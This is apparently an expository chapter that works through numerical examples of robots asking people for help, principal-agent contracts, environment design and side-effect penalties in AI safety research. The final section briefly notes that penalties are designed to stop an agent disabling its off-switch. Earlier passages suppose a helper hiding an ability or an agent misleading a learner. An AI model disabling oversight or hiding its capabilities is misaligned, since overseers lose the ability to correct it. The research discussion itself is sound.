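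Whether the robot should ask again after a refusal depends on how much the refusal changes the odds of a yes. If each answer were independent of the last, the second request would have the same odds as the first, so a robot that was right to ask once should keep asking. But suppose half of all users always open the door and the other half never do. The first request has a *p* of 0.5 and is just worth making if interruptions carry no penalty. After a refusal, *p* is zero, and the robot should go round.

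Asking a user who is unlikely to help may still be worthwhile if the robot will meet that user again, partly because, as with the trial of the door opener, the robot learns from the first attempt. Suppose only 30 per cent of users always help and the rest never do. Ignoring the interruption, a first request loses the robot 0.27 points on average. If the user turns out to be helpful, the robot saves 0.81 points on every later trip. The expected saving is therefore 0.24 points per later trip, so the robot should ask if it has at least two more trips to make after this one.

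### Wording the request

A user who always agrees to help may still open the wrong door. Let *e* be the probability that they open the right one. If the robot can see the door, a mistake is no worse than a refusal, so asking is worthwhile only if *e* is above 0.47. If the robot can find out only by trying "down", a mistake wastes another step, and the threshold rises to 0.63. In a corridor with two doors, "please open the door" might work half the time, which is just above the first threshold but below the second.

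*Recovering from Failure by Asking for Help* (Knepper, Tellex and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that makes a robot's requests more specific. The robot detects a failure, asks a person aloud for the help it needs, and carries on by itself once the person has fixed the problem. One of its requests is "Please give me the white table leg that is on the black table." The colour and location together distinguish that leg from the others. The method is called inverse semantics because it starts from the action the robot needs and searches for words that a listener would understand as a request for it.

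At the door, a robot that can't see it would improve its score from −3.00 to −2.01 by making a more specific request that raised *e* from 0.5 to 0.95. But if the longer request took an extra step to say, the score would be −2.81, which is worse than going round.

People are also more likely to help a robot that asks politely, gives a reason, says the matter is urgent or needs only a little help, according to earlier findings cited in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021). Giving a reason takes time, so the robot should give one only if it raises *p* enough to make up for the delay.

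### When a question is worth stopping for

*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes CoBot, an office robot at Carnegie Mellon University that guided visitors between meetings. CoBot could plan a route through the building, but it had no arms, so it needed the visitor to open doors and pick up coffee. It also sometimes lost track of its position, and the visitor could then correct it by clicking on a map.

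CoBot estimates its position from WiFi signals and keeps many guesses at once. The researchers identified two signs of trouble. The guesses might have a standard deviation of more than two metres, or they might imply different next moves, such as turning and going straight on. On a route of 818 metres with twelve meetings, the researchers compared four rules for asking with a version that never asked. The last column below divides the reduction in driving time by the number of requests.

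| When the robot asks | Requests | Seconds waiting for help | Seconds driving | Seconds of driving saved per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1,666 | – |
| Guesses are widely spread | 25 | 200 | 1,523 | 5.7 |
| Guesses disagree about the next move | 38 | 304 | 1,495 | 4.5 |
| Either | 62 | 496 | 1,511 | 2.5 |
| Both | 8 | 64 | 1,547 | 14.9 |

Asking for help saved CoBot time overall only under the strictest rule for when to ask. Under that rule, it finished in 1,653 seconds, including other stops, which was 39 seconds sooner than when it never asked. When it asked at either sign of trouble, it took 2,015 seconds. The waiting time works out to exactly eight seconds per request under every rule, which suggests that the researchers used a fixed allowance. If each answer had taken five seconds longer, even the strictest rule would have saved no time.

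The strictest rule avoided many questions whose answers wouldn't have changed what the robot did. A robot in a corridor should go straight on even if it doesn't know how far along it is. When CoBot asked for help whenever its guesses about its location were widely spread, 16 of its 25 questions came in corridors, but under the strictest rule it asked none there. If it noticed only one sign of trouble under this rule, it revised its plan and kept moving.

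KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023) uses a similar test for robots that plan with a language model. The robot asks for help when more than one action seems plausible. This test alone doesn't show whether the answer is worth the interruption. If two routes are almost equally good, the robot may do better to pick one without asking.

Rosenthal and colleagues also invited five people who had never been in the building to follow CoBot to four meetings each. Four thought it asked too many questions, although it had asked all five nearly the same number. Four said they would use it again, and the fifth said he would if it asked fewer questions. Five people are too few to establish a general cost per question, but their different reactions support the researchers' proposal to set that cost separately for each visitor.

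### Where to look for a helper

The visitors were already beside CoBot when it needed help, but a robot working alone has to find someone to ask. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, model people as sources of information who may be out or give a wrong answer. The robot learns how available and accurate people are while it carries out its tasks, so nobody has to measure this beforehand.

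Some help is possible only in a particular place. The robot CoBot can't press lift buttons, so it needs somebody at the lift. It can wait for somebody already planning to use the lift, who can help with little extra effort. Or it can go to an office and bring somebody back, which is often quicker but more disruptive. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about this choice. When somebody was in a nearby office and somebody might also be at the lift, respondents said the robot should check the lift first 60 per cent of the time. For help making coffee, they said it should check the kitchen first 80 per cent of the time. Most were willing to walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17 per cent would come from anywhere in the building.

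If nobody at the lift helps, CoBot chooses the office with the lowest expected cost. In simplified notation, that cost is

$$T+a\Big[I+w\big(H+a_hU+(1-e)(F+R)\big)+(1-w)R\Big]+(1-a)R$$

The robot's trip to the office has cost *T*. Somebody is in with probability *a*, and interrupting them has cost *I*. They agree to help with probability *w*, and their walk to the lift has cost *H*. Somebody else is already there with probability *a*h, in which case making the helper feel unnecessary has cost *U*. The helper succeeds with probability *e*. A failure has cost *F*, and having to look for somebody else has cost *R*. The robot bears *T*, while the helper bears *I*, *H* and *U*.

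Under the formula, a more distant office can have a lower expected cost. Suppose the occupants of two offices are both in, helpers never fail, and nobody else will be at the lift. An interruption costs 0.5 points and a new search costs 8. The nearer office is one point away for both the robot and the helper, but its occupant agrees three times in ten, so the expected cost is 7.4. The expected cost is 7.0 for the other office, which is three points away for both but whose occupant agrees nine times in ten.

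In the full model, the cost of a new search depends on which offices the robot hasn't yet tried. A robot could visit 28 offices in about 3 × 10²⁹ different orders. Rosenthal and Veloso replace this calculation with a constant that is larger than the cost of successfully asking at any office. This gives every refusal the same cost, even though the robot might only have to go to the next room after one refusal and have to cross the building after another.

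CoBot also needs a rule for how long to wait at the lift before trying the offices. Its rule comes from the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long they will keep skiing has to choose between renting and buying skis. The skier rents until the total rent equals the price of the skis, and then buys them. Similarly, if it takes three minutes to fetch somebody from an office, the robot waits three minutes at the lift before it leaves. The whole process then takes about six minutes at most, twice as long as going to the offices immediately.

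The researchers had first modelled people as arriving at random at a steady rate, but found that the robot then never left the lift. In such a model, the expected remaining wait is the same after ten minutes as at the start, so a robot that was right to wait at first never has a reason to stop. If people come every five minutes on average and fetching somebody takes three, the robot should either go immediately or, if it counts the interruption as worse than a two-minute delay, stay until somebody comes. A limited wait makes more sense when the rate is unknown. For example, the lift is less busy during lectures, so a long wait suggests that nobody will arrive soon.

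In simulations, a robot that only waited took an average of five minutes to find help on the busier floor and ten on the quieter one. A robot that went straight to the offices almost always found somebody in less than three minutes. A robot that combined the two methods took longer than that but less time than one that only waited, and it visited half as many offices on the busier floor and 20 per cent fewer on the quieter one. These reductions are plausible because, if people arrived at random, somebody would come within three minutes 45 per cent of the time on the busier floor and 26 per cent on the quieter one.

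During the first phase in the real building, CoBot only waited at the lift for help. It completed 66 tasks on more than one floor, with an average wait of one minute, because people were following it out of curiosity and helped sooner. By the second phase the novelty had worn off, and CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds before going to look for somebody. Early trials can therefore overestimate how readily people will help once they are used to the robot.

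### Asking the same people again

A robot that works in one building will meet the same people many times. In the survey by Rosenthal and Veloso, respondents' willingness to help depended on how recently the robot had asked, how often it had asked in the past week and whether they were in a meeting. After a first request, 69 per cent said they would help again within eight hours. This fell to 47 per cent if they had walked to the lift and found that somebody else had arrived who could have helped. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and may act differently in practice.

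Nanavati and colleagues measured how people responded to a robot's requests for help in a virtual office. Each of 140 online participants controlled an IT administrator who went from room to room maintaining computers, often against a time limit. A mail robot sometimes stopped them and asked them to lead it to a room. It asked some participants for help at one in five encounters and others at every encounter. Participants gave accurate help in response to 29 per cent of the 1,260 requests, ignored 45 per cent and clicked "can't help" for 21 per cent. In most of the remaining cases, they gave inaccurate help or agreed by mistake.

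The researchers fitted a model in which the probability of helping is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}},\qquad f=h-0.05-5.90\,b-8.60\,b\rho$$

Here *b* is the shortest time in which the person could reach their next task, divided by the time available. The share of recent encounters in which the robot asked for help is ρ, and *h* is the person's underlying helpfulness, which is zero for a typical person. The formula gives these probabilities for somebody typical:

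| Person's situation | Robot asks at one encounter in five | Robot asks every time |
|---|---|---|
| Free time | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough time to help and finish the task | 24% | 11% |
| Just enough time for the task alone | 7% | 1% |

Frequent requests had no significant effect on help when people had free time, but reduced it when they were busy. The decline may not be smooth, because the raw results rose and fell between the lowest and highest frequencies. Differences between people affected help more than the frequency of requests did. For people with free time, the model gives a 92 per cent chance of help from somebody one standard deviation more helpful than average, and 8 per cent from somebody one standard deviation less helpful.

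If these figures applied to the robot at the door, a typical user with free time would barely pass the limit of 0.47 and fall well short of 0.80. But opening a door is less trouble than leading a robot across a building, and the participants would never have to work with the robot again. Nanavati and colleagues expect the same factors to matter in real offices, but with different numbers.

They then used the model to decide when the robot should ask. The robot earned 1 point for reaching the correct room and lost 0.2 for each request. If it didn't get help, it picked one of 31 rooms at random. For a single encounter, asking is worthwhile when the chance of help is above about 21 per cent. This limit is much lower than the one at the door because the alternative to asking is guessing among 31 rooms, which is far worse than taking a three-step route.

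The robot doesn't know a person's helpfulness at first, so it sometimes asks to find out. A refusal lowers its estimate only gradually, because the person may have refused for a reason that the model leaves out. In a second experiment, 100 people each tried this planner and one of two simpler versions. Over 20 encounters, the averages were:

| What the planner considers | Requests | Times helped | Correct rooms | Score |
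|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person and the situation | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 2.74 |
| The situation only | 9.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.87 |
| The person only | 10.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 1.80 |

About half of the full planner's requests succeeded, compared with a third for the simpler versions. Results varied widely between participants, but the differences in score were statistically significant. The underlying model still leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. In the first experiment, it predicted 78 per cent of responses correctly, compared with 69 per cent for a model that always predicted no help.

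A planner that learns who is helpful will also keep asking the same people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could place more of the work on women, because people often expect them to be more helpful. They suggest penalizing the planner for asking the same person repeatedly.

The robot could also ask for a lasting change. Suppose it asks the user to leave the door open for ten trips, and gives up asking if the user refuses. It still loses one step and 0.5 points for the interruption, but success also saves 1.71 points on each of the nine later trips. The break-even probability falls from 0.80 to about 0.07. The user may be less willing to agree to this than to open the door once, but the larger request is still worth making unless the user is very unlikely to agree. Some participants in the virtual office said their willingness to help depended on whether the robot was improving, but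 it never learned the layout, so it needed the same kind of help each time.

### Strangers in the street

Outdoor robots often have to rely on people they will never meet again. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch give the example of delivery robots that can't press the button at a traffic light, and propose playful requests to encourage passers-by to help. The thesis *Designing help-seeking strategies and affordances for non-humanoid robots in public spaces* observes that robots don't yet seem to ask people nearby for help very often when stuck or lost, although this could make it much simpler to get them moving again.

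Whether a robot should keep asking strangers for help depends on its alternative. Suppose the robot at the door can ask one passer-by per step, and only one in ten will open the door. If it asks until someone does, it loses 5.7 points on average, more than twice as many as it would lose by going round. But if it would otherwise be stuck, it should keep asking, because a robot that never reaches its goal loses ten points. This is still true if it loses 0.5 points for each interruption, which raises its average loss to 8.4.

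## Helpers with aims of their own

When a passer-by opens the door, the robot can see that they have helped. It can't as easily tell whether a caretaker whose job is to keep the door open has done the work. If the robot finds the door shut, the caretaker may have wedged it open before somebody else shut it, or may never have left the office. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal, here the robot's owner, wants a result that depends on the caretaker's effort, but can see only the result.

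### Paying for effort that nobody sees

Suppose the robot makes one trip from A each morning and can see the door. Other people happen to leave the door open on three mornings in ten. If the caretaker makes a round with a wedge, the door is open on nine in ten. The round adds 0.6 × 1.71, or 1.03 points a day. If the caretaker's effort is worth 0.8 points and the owner can see that effort, the owner can pay exactly 0.8 for the round and keep 0.23.

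If the owner sees only the door, the pay has to depend on the door. Let *w* be a fixed wage and *b* a bonus for an open door. The door is open with probability *p*₁ if the caretaker makes the effort and *p*₀ otherwise. The effort costs the caretaker *c*, and the caretaker could earn *u* elsewhere. The contract must satisfy two conditions:

$$w+p_1b-c\;\ge\;u\qquad\text{(participation)}$$

$$w+p_1b-c\;\ge\;w+p_0b\qquad\text{(incentive)}$$

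The first condition ensures that the helper accepts the job, and the second ensures that the helper makes the effort. The wage cancels out of the second, so raising it gives the helper no more reason to open the door. The smallest bonus that works is *c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀), which is 1.33 points here. The owner pays it nine times in ten, an average of 1.20 points a day, for a change worth 1.03. The owner should therefore not offer the contract, even though the round is worth more than the effort it takes.

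| Caretaker's effort | Owner's net gain if effort is visible | Smallest bonus | Average bonus paid | Owner's net gain if effort is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 1.33 | 1.20 | −0.17 |
| 1.1 | −0.07 | 1.83 | 1.65 | −0.62 |

When the effort costs between 0.68 and 1.03 points, the round is worth making but the owner can't profitably pay for it.

The extra expense arises because the caretaker sometimes collects the bonus by luck. A caretaker who stays in the office still earns 0.3 × 1.33, or 0.4 points a day, so the contract must leave a hard-working caretaker at least 0.4 points better off too. The owner could recover this by charging the caretaker 0.4 points each morning for the chance to earn the bonus. But most models rule this out by assuming limited liability, meaning that payments go only from the principal to the helper. *The Complexity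 of Contracts* (2020) compares this assumption to a helper's dislike of risk, since in both cases the principal can bear a loss more easily. *Bayesian Agency* (2021) explains that, under limited liability, the participation condition holds automatically if the helper could earn nothing elsewhere and has an action that costs nothing.

Another remedy is to reward a result that luck is less likely to produce. Suppose the owner needs two such doors open, for separate trips, and the caretaker decides about both before seeing either result. Each door takes 0.8 points of effort. The owner offers 2.22 points if both doors are open and nothing otherwise. If the doors' results are independent, both will be open by luck 9% of the time. The average payment falls from 2.40 points for two separate bonuses to 1.80, which is less than the 2.05 points that the two rounds are worth.

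In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the helper spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the helper still doesn't act as the principal would like. When the effort costs 0.8 points and the owner doesn't hire the caretaker, the agency cost is the 0.23 points a day that the two of them could have shared. A sensor that recorded the round for 0.05 points a day would reduce the agency cost to 0.05. So would a photograph of the wedged door, if taking it cost the caretaker 0.05 points a day and the owner could trust it.

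But monitoring can also be wasteful. When the effort costs 0.5 points, the caretaker makes the round even without a sensor and receives 0.25 points more than the effort costs. The owner loses that 0.25, but the two of them together do not. If the owner installed a sensor that cost 0.20, the owner would gain 0.05 points a day and the caretaker would lose 0.25, a combined loss of 0.20.

### Doing the job or buying it

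The owner could avoid relying on a caretaker by fitting the robot with an arm. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms do some work themselves rather than buy it from others because using a market has its own costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a separate contract for each exchange. A firm does a job itself when organising the work internally costs less than buying it.

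Suppose the robot will make fifty trips, and having the door opened would save 85.5 points in total. An arm would use 65 points. A helper charges 0.6 points to open the door, but finding the helper, agreeing terms and checking the work take another 0.8 each time. Fifty separate deals would take 70 points, so the arm is better. A single contract for all fifty trips might take 3 points to negotiate, or 33 in total with the fees, which would make hiring the helper much better than the arm.

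Nobody can list in advance every event that might affect a long contract, so the contract will have gaps. The helper may fall ill, the office may change the lock, or the robot may need to come at night. Williamson, who developed Coase's approach from the 1970s onward, argued that these gaps matter most when one side has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship. The owner can choose among several helpers before making such an investment, but afterwards depends on one, who can use a gap in the contract to demand better terms.

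For example, suppose the helper is a company whose door system responds only to its own electronic tag. Fitting the tag costs 30 points, and no other system accepts it. Fees and negotiation add 33 points, for a total of 63, slightly less than the arm costs. But once the owner has fitted the tag, the company can ask for more than 0.6 points a trip. The owner would pay up to 1.30 before buying the arm instead. If they settle halfway, at 0.95, the owner gains 5 points in total, compared with 20.5 from buying the arm at the start. If the company gets the full 1.30, the owner loses 12.5.

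An owner who expects this will buy the arm, even though the tag would have been cheaper at the original price. A fixed price for all fifty trips would help if the contract were hard to reopen. A tag that worked with a second company's system would also help. Owning the door system would solve the problem too, because an asset's owner usually decides how to use it in cases the contract doesn't cover. Economists call this power a control right, and the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists it among the main ideas in work on incomplete contracts.

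But ownership doesn't remove the problem of hidden effort. If the owner buys the door system and hires somebody to maintain it, that person's effort may be as hard to see as the caretaker's.

### Setting the world for somebody else

So far, the owner has influenced a helper through pay. One party can also influence another by changing its surroundings. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) sets out a framework for this, in which an "interested party" makes limited changes to an agent's environment to influence its decisions. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes) gives the examples of a teacher who wants to promote certain study habits and an online retailer who wants customers to write reviews.

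The interested party moves first, and the framework covers agents whose way of deciding is known or only partly known. When it is only partly known, the interested party can try a change, watch the response and use it to choose the next change. Choosing a change can be hard even when the agent is well understood. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) reviews early work on paying an agent in an MDP. Linear programming can efficiently find payments that make the agent follow a given policy, but choosing which policy to pay for is NP-hard.

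*Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) studies a configurator, an interested party that changes the transition probabilities. The configurator and the agent have separate rewards, as the supermarket owner and the customers do. In each episode, the configurator chooses from a finite list of configurations, and the agent then follows a policy that maximizes its own reward. The configurator knows its own reward and the transition probabilities under each configuration, but has to learn how the agent will respond.

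One of their test problems is a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the middle of the left side and wants to reach the middle of the right side quickly. The configurator earns a point for every step the agent spends in the central cell, where an obstacle blocks the agent's move to the exit with probability *p*. Ignoring the agent's occasional slips and the limit on episode length, the direct route takes 1 + 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average, and the way round takes four. The two are equal when *p* is two thirds, and the obstacle then holds the agent in the centre for three steps on average. If *p* is any higher, the agent spends at most one step there.

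The configurator's best choice is therefore the exact point where the agent is about to change its route. At that point the agent has several equally good policies, and Ramponi and colleagues assume it picks the one the configurator prefers. In practice, a configurator unsure of the agent's preferences would do better to stay a little below two thirds.

They measure learning by regret, which is the total reward the configurator loses by not having used the best configuration from the start. They compare three methods:

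| Method | What the configurator observes | How regret grows |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | Its own total reward in each episode | Without limit, but ever more slowly |
| Action feedback | Also the agent's states and actions | Up to a limit proportional to the number of configurations |
| Reward feedback | Also noisy readings of the agent's reward | Up to a limit that need not depend on the number of configurations |

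UCB1, a standard method, treats each configuration as a slot machine with an unknown average payout. It has to keep testing configurations that look poor in case their payouts so far were unlucky. The second method relies on the agent always responding to the same configuration in the same way. One visit to a state reveals an action the agent is willing to take there, so there is a finite amount to discover. The third method also relies on the agent's reward being the same in every configuration. For example, a shop that learns which products a customer wants can predict the customer's path through a layout it has never tried. To remove the dependence on the number of configurations, Ramponi and colleagues assume that the agent has some minimum chance of visiting every state in every configuration.

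The limit they prove for the second method is at least proportional to *MH*³*S*², where *M* is the number of configurations, *H* the number of steps in an episode and *S* the number of states. With ten configurations, ten steps and nine states, that product is 810,000. A configurator can lose at most 20,000 in 2,000 episodes of ten steps, so the proof alone gives little information about an experiment of that size. In the experiment, though, the third method stopped choosing inferior configurations in fewer than 500 episodes, whether it had ten or thirty to choose from, while UCB1's regret kept rising.

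Two assumptions limit how far these results apply. Ramponi and colleagues leave out the cost of changing the configuration, which a supermarket would incur whenever it tried a new layout. They also assume that the agent responds only to the current configuration. A customer who knew the shop was learning might walk past a favourite product for a few weeks so that the shop didn't surround it with expensive ones.

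Some configurators are rewarded when the agent does badly. *Learning to Design Games* (Zhang et al., 2018) describes a method that generates mazes to challenge the agent solving them. Ramponi and colleagues point out that when the configurator's reward is exactly opposed to the agent's, the agent learns a policy that prepares it for the worst environment the configurator could choose.

### Finding out what the other party can do

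Even a configurator that shares the agent's aims can choose badly if it misjudges the agent's abilities. *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments* shows this in a simulated game of minigolf. The configurator chooses the length of the putter, and the agent chooses how hard to hit the ball. Overshooting the hole ends the game with a large penalty. One agent perceives both its distance from the hole and the friction of the green, and does best with a putter of length 5. The other perceives only the distance, so it has to play more cautiously and does best with a length of 11.5. The second agent performed notably worse when the configurator gave it the putter that suited the first.

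To discover what an agent can do, the supervisor watches it act and fits a policy to its behaviour. The policy has a number of adjustable parameters, such as how much the force of a shot depends on friction. A parameter that the agent can't control stays at zero. For each parameter, the supervisor calculates how likely the observed behaviour is when the parameter is free to vary, *L*, and when it is fixed at zero, *L*₀. The test statistic is

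$$\lambda=2\,(\log L-\log L_0)$$

If λ is large enough, the supervisor concludes that the agent controls the parameter. With ten parameters and a 5 per cent limit on the overall chance of a false finding, λ must exceed about 7.9, which means the behaviour must be about 50 times more likely with the parameter than without it. In minigolf, a supervisor who used this test to choose the putter did about as well as one who knew the agent's abilities.

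Testing one parameter at a time can fail when two parameters can do the same job, because neither seems necessary while the other is available. Testing every combination avoids this but requires 1,024 tests for ten parameters. In a driving simulation where the supervisor had to work out which sensors the agent could use, testing one at a time did better with little data. With more data, testing every combination came close to identifying the right sensors in every run.

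A parameter may also be zero because the agent has no use for it. A robot with an arm will never touch a door handle if the doors where it works are always open. Its supervisor can learn more by shutting a door and watching. The same paper tests this idea on a five-by-five grid, where the supervisor could change the agent's start and goal. The supervisor missed fewer of the agent's real abilities when it chose a start and goal that made an ability it was unsure about useful than when it watched the agent in the original grid.

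The method relies on the agent doing its best. A helper with different aims, such as avoiding extra work, might hide an ability, and the test would count the helper as unable. Even a well-meaning helper may not act optimally. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) addresses this difficulty in a related problem, where a designer makes small changes to an environment so that an observer can more easily infer an agent's goal. It uses machine learning to cover agents whose behavior isn't close to optimal.

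### Contracts between learning agents

Paying a helper doesn't change the building's rules, but it changes the owner's transition probabilities, because the door is more likely to be open when the robot arrives. Ivanov and colleagues use this observation to extend contracts to a sequence of decisions. In each state, the principal offers payments that depend on the outcome. The helper sees the offer and chooses an action the principal can't observe, and the outcome determines the next state. If either one's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP.

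The paper's example has two rounds. In each, the helper can choose an action that takes 0.8 points of effort and produces a good outcome nine times in ten, or one that takes no effort and does so one time in ten. The principal gains 1.56 points from a good outcome. As with the caretaker, the smallest sufficient bonus is the effort divided by the increase in the probability of a good outcome, 0.8/0.8, or 1 point. With that bonus, the principal expects to keep 0.5 points per round, and the helper 0.1.

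The principal could do better by threatening to offer no bonus in the second round if the first went badly, provided the helper believed the threat. The helper would then have an extra reason to try, and a first bonus of 0.9 would be enough. The principal's total would rise from 1 point to 1.04, and the helper's would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. But one time in ten the first round goes badly despite the helper's effort, and the principal would then lose by carrying out the threat. A helper who understands this has no reason to believe the threat.

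Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's policy is the best response to the other's from every state onwards. Their algorithm finds the helper's best response to the current offers, then the principal's best offers given that response, and repeats. They prove that the algorithm finds an equilibrium in at most *T* + 1 rounds if the interaction lasts *T* steps, because each round settles at least one more step, working back from the end. If the interaction has no fixed end, the algorithm may never converge.

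When both sides learn their policies from experience, small errors in the offers can matter a great deal. If the caretaker's effort costs 0.5 points, the right bonus is 0.83. An owner who offers 0.82 gets no effort and still pays when somebody else leaves the door open, which loses 0.25 points a day. An owner who offers 0.90 still gains 0.22. Paying slightly too much is therefore safer. Ivanov and colleagues call this nudging and prove that it can limit the loss from learning errors. In tests on randomly generated problems, the principal came within 1 to 2 per cent of the best possible result even without nudging.

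They also tested the approach on the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a seven-by-seven grid. Each agent earns 1 point for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for the other colour, so their combined reward is highest when each collects only its own colour. Agents that learn selfishly don't do this. A principal that aimed to raise the combined reward brought it close to the maximum by giving the agents extra reward equal to just over 30 per cent of that total. The result held when new agents learned from scratch under the principal's offers, and the new agents followed its recommendations in about 80 to 90 per cent of states.

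But the Coin Game leaves out the hardest part of the caretaker problem, because the principal sees what both agents do. While it was learning, the principal also had access to the agents' own value estimates, which a real employer would not have.

More recent work favours simpler contracts for this reason. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give the growing number of interacting AI agents as one reason to study contracts computationally. They explain why the best contract for a given model can be opaque and brittle, and turn to linear contracts, which pay the helper a fixed share of the principal's gains. According to *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024), if the principal knows only the cost and average reward of each action, no contract has a better worst case than the best linear one.

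A fixed share protects the owner because the caretaker can earn more only by saving the robot more steps. If the bonus depended on an inspection at noon, the caretaker could open the door just before noon and let it shut afterwards. But when the principal knows more about the agents, other contracts can achieve more. In the Coin Game, payments tailored to each state achieved much more than a fixed share of the combined reward, for the same total budget. If the door can only end up open or shut, the owner doesn't have to choose between a bonus and a fixed share, because a bonus of 0.83 points is also 49 per cent of the 1.71 points that an open door saves.

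## Harm to others and gains that are not real

A caretaker who earns a bonus for an open door has no reason to ask who needs it shut, and the robot's owner may not ask either. Neither J(θ) nor C(θ) includes a loss to somebody in the next room unless the modeller adds it. The rule J(θ) − C(θ) can also go wrong when nobody else is harmed, because J relies on some measurement of success, and a change may improve the measurement without improving anything else.

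### Counting every task

Kirsh's example of the first problem is the nutcracking stone that may alert predators. He proposes judging a change by the animal's total performance across all its tasks. A change is acceptable if it improves performance on some tasks without worsening it on any, which economists call a Pareto improvement, or if the gains on some tasks outweigh the losses on others.

The test extends to an office if the sum includes other people's tasks. Suppose the robot makes five trips a day from A, and a colleague in B records interviews, which go badly when the door is open. The owner can have the door held open all day or install an opener that shuts it again after each trip. In points per day:

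| Change | Robot's saving | Cost of the change | Colleague's loss | Score without the colleague | Score with the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the door open | 8.55 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.55 | 1.55 |
| Self-closing opener | 8.55 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 5.55 | 4.35 |

An owner who looks only at the robot holds the door open. Once the colleague counts, the opener is better by 2.80 points.

Both changes pass the second version of Kirsh's test and fail the first. The difference matters more in an office than for a chimpanzee that cracks more nuts but meets more predators, because the chimpanzee bears its own loss. Here the owner gains and the colleague loses, and unlike a user who agrees to an interruption, the colleague may never have had a say. If the owner compensated the colleague for the loss of 1.2 points, the opener would leave nobody worse off and the owner would still be 4.35 points ahead.

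### Penalising effects that nobody listed

The owner can add the colleague to the sum only after finding out about the interviews. AI safety researchers have therefore looked for penalties that discourage disruption in general, without a list of things to protect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two parts. One is a baseline state *b*, which stands for how the world would otherwise have been. The other is a measure *d* of how far the actual state *x* has moved from it. At each step the agent receives

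$$r(x_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(x_{t+1};b_{t+1})$$

where β sets the weight of the penalty.

A simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Its weakness is that once a return is impossible, the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases counts no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead. Let R(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, which is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it can't. (A version with a discount factor gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.) The measure is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set *S*:

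$$d_{RR}(x;b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\{R(b;y)-R(x;y),\,0\}$$

The robot's four cells and two door positions make eight states. The robot can reach all eight as long as users will open or shut the door on request. If the owner removes the door for good, the four states with a shut door become unreachable, and the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. When β is above 3.42, incurring this penalty once outweighs the 1.71 points that the gap saves on a single trip. If the user only opens the door, the robot can still reach every state, so there is no penalty.

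Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and cannot get it out again. The agent can also take a slightly longer route, pushing the box sideways to a spot from which it can be pushed back. Agents with no penalty took the shortest route. So did agents with the simple measure, which gives both routes the full penalty because neither lets the agent restore the exact starting position. Agents with relative reachability took the longer route, because a cornered box makes many more states unreachable.

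Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a list of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent several auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. Let *q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*) be the most that the agent could earn from auxiliary reward *i* if it took action *a* now, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

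$$r(x,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|q_i(x,a)-q_i(x,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i q_i(x,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the robot's auxiliary goals are to reach X1, X2 and B, each worth 1 point on arrival, and that asking is certain to get the door opened. If the robot asks now, B is worth 0.9. If it does nothing for a step, it can still ask on the next one, so B is worth 0.81. The other two goals are worth 0.9 and 0.81 either way. The penalty is 0.09/2.52 of λ, or about 3.6 per cent.

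The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble whatever the designer wants to protect. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to stop the agent from pushing the box into a corner. They say this works because many goals depend on the same things. A broken machine, for example, hinders every goal that involves it.

Turner and colleagues' formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which is why the robot incurs a penalty for a shorter route. They wanted to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. A penalty on losses alone would not do this, because the agent would be keeping abilities it would otherwise have lost. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hold an agent back from improving its surroundings, which is a serious objection if the agent is looking for useful changes to make.

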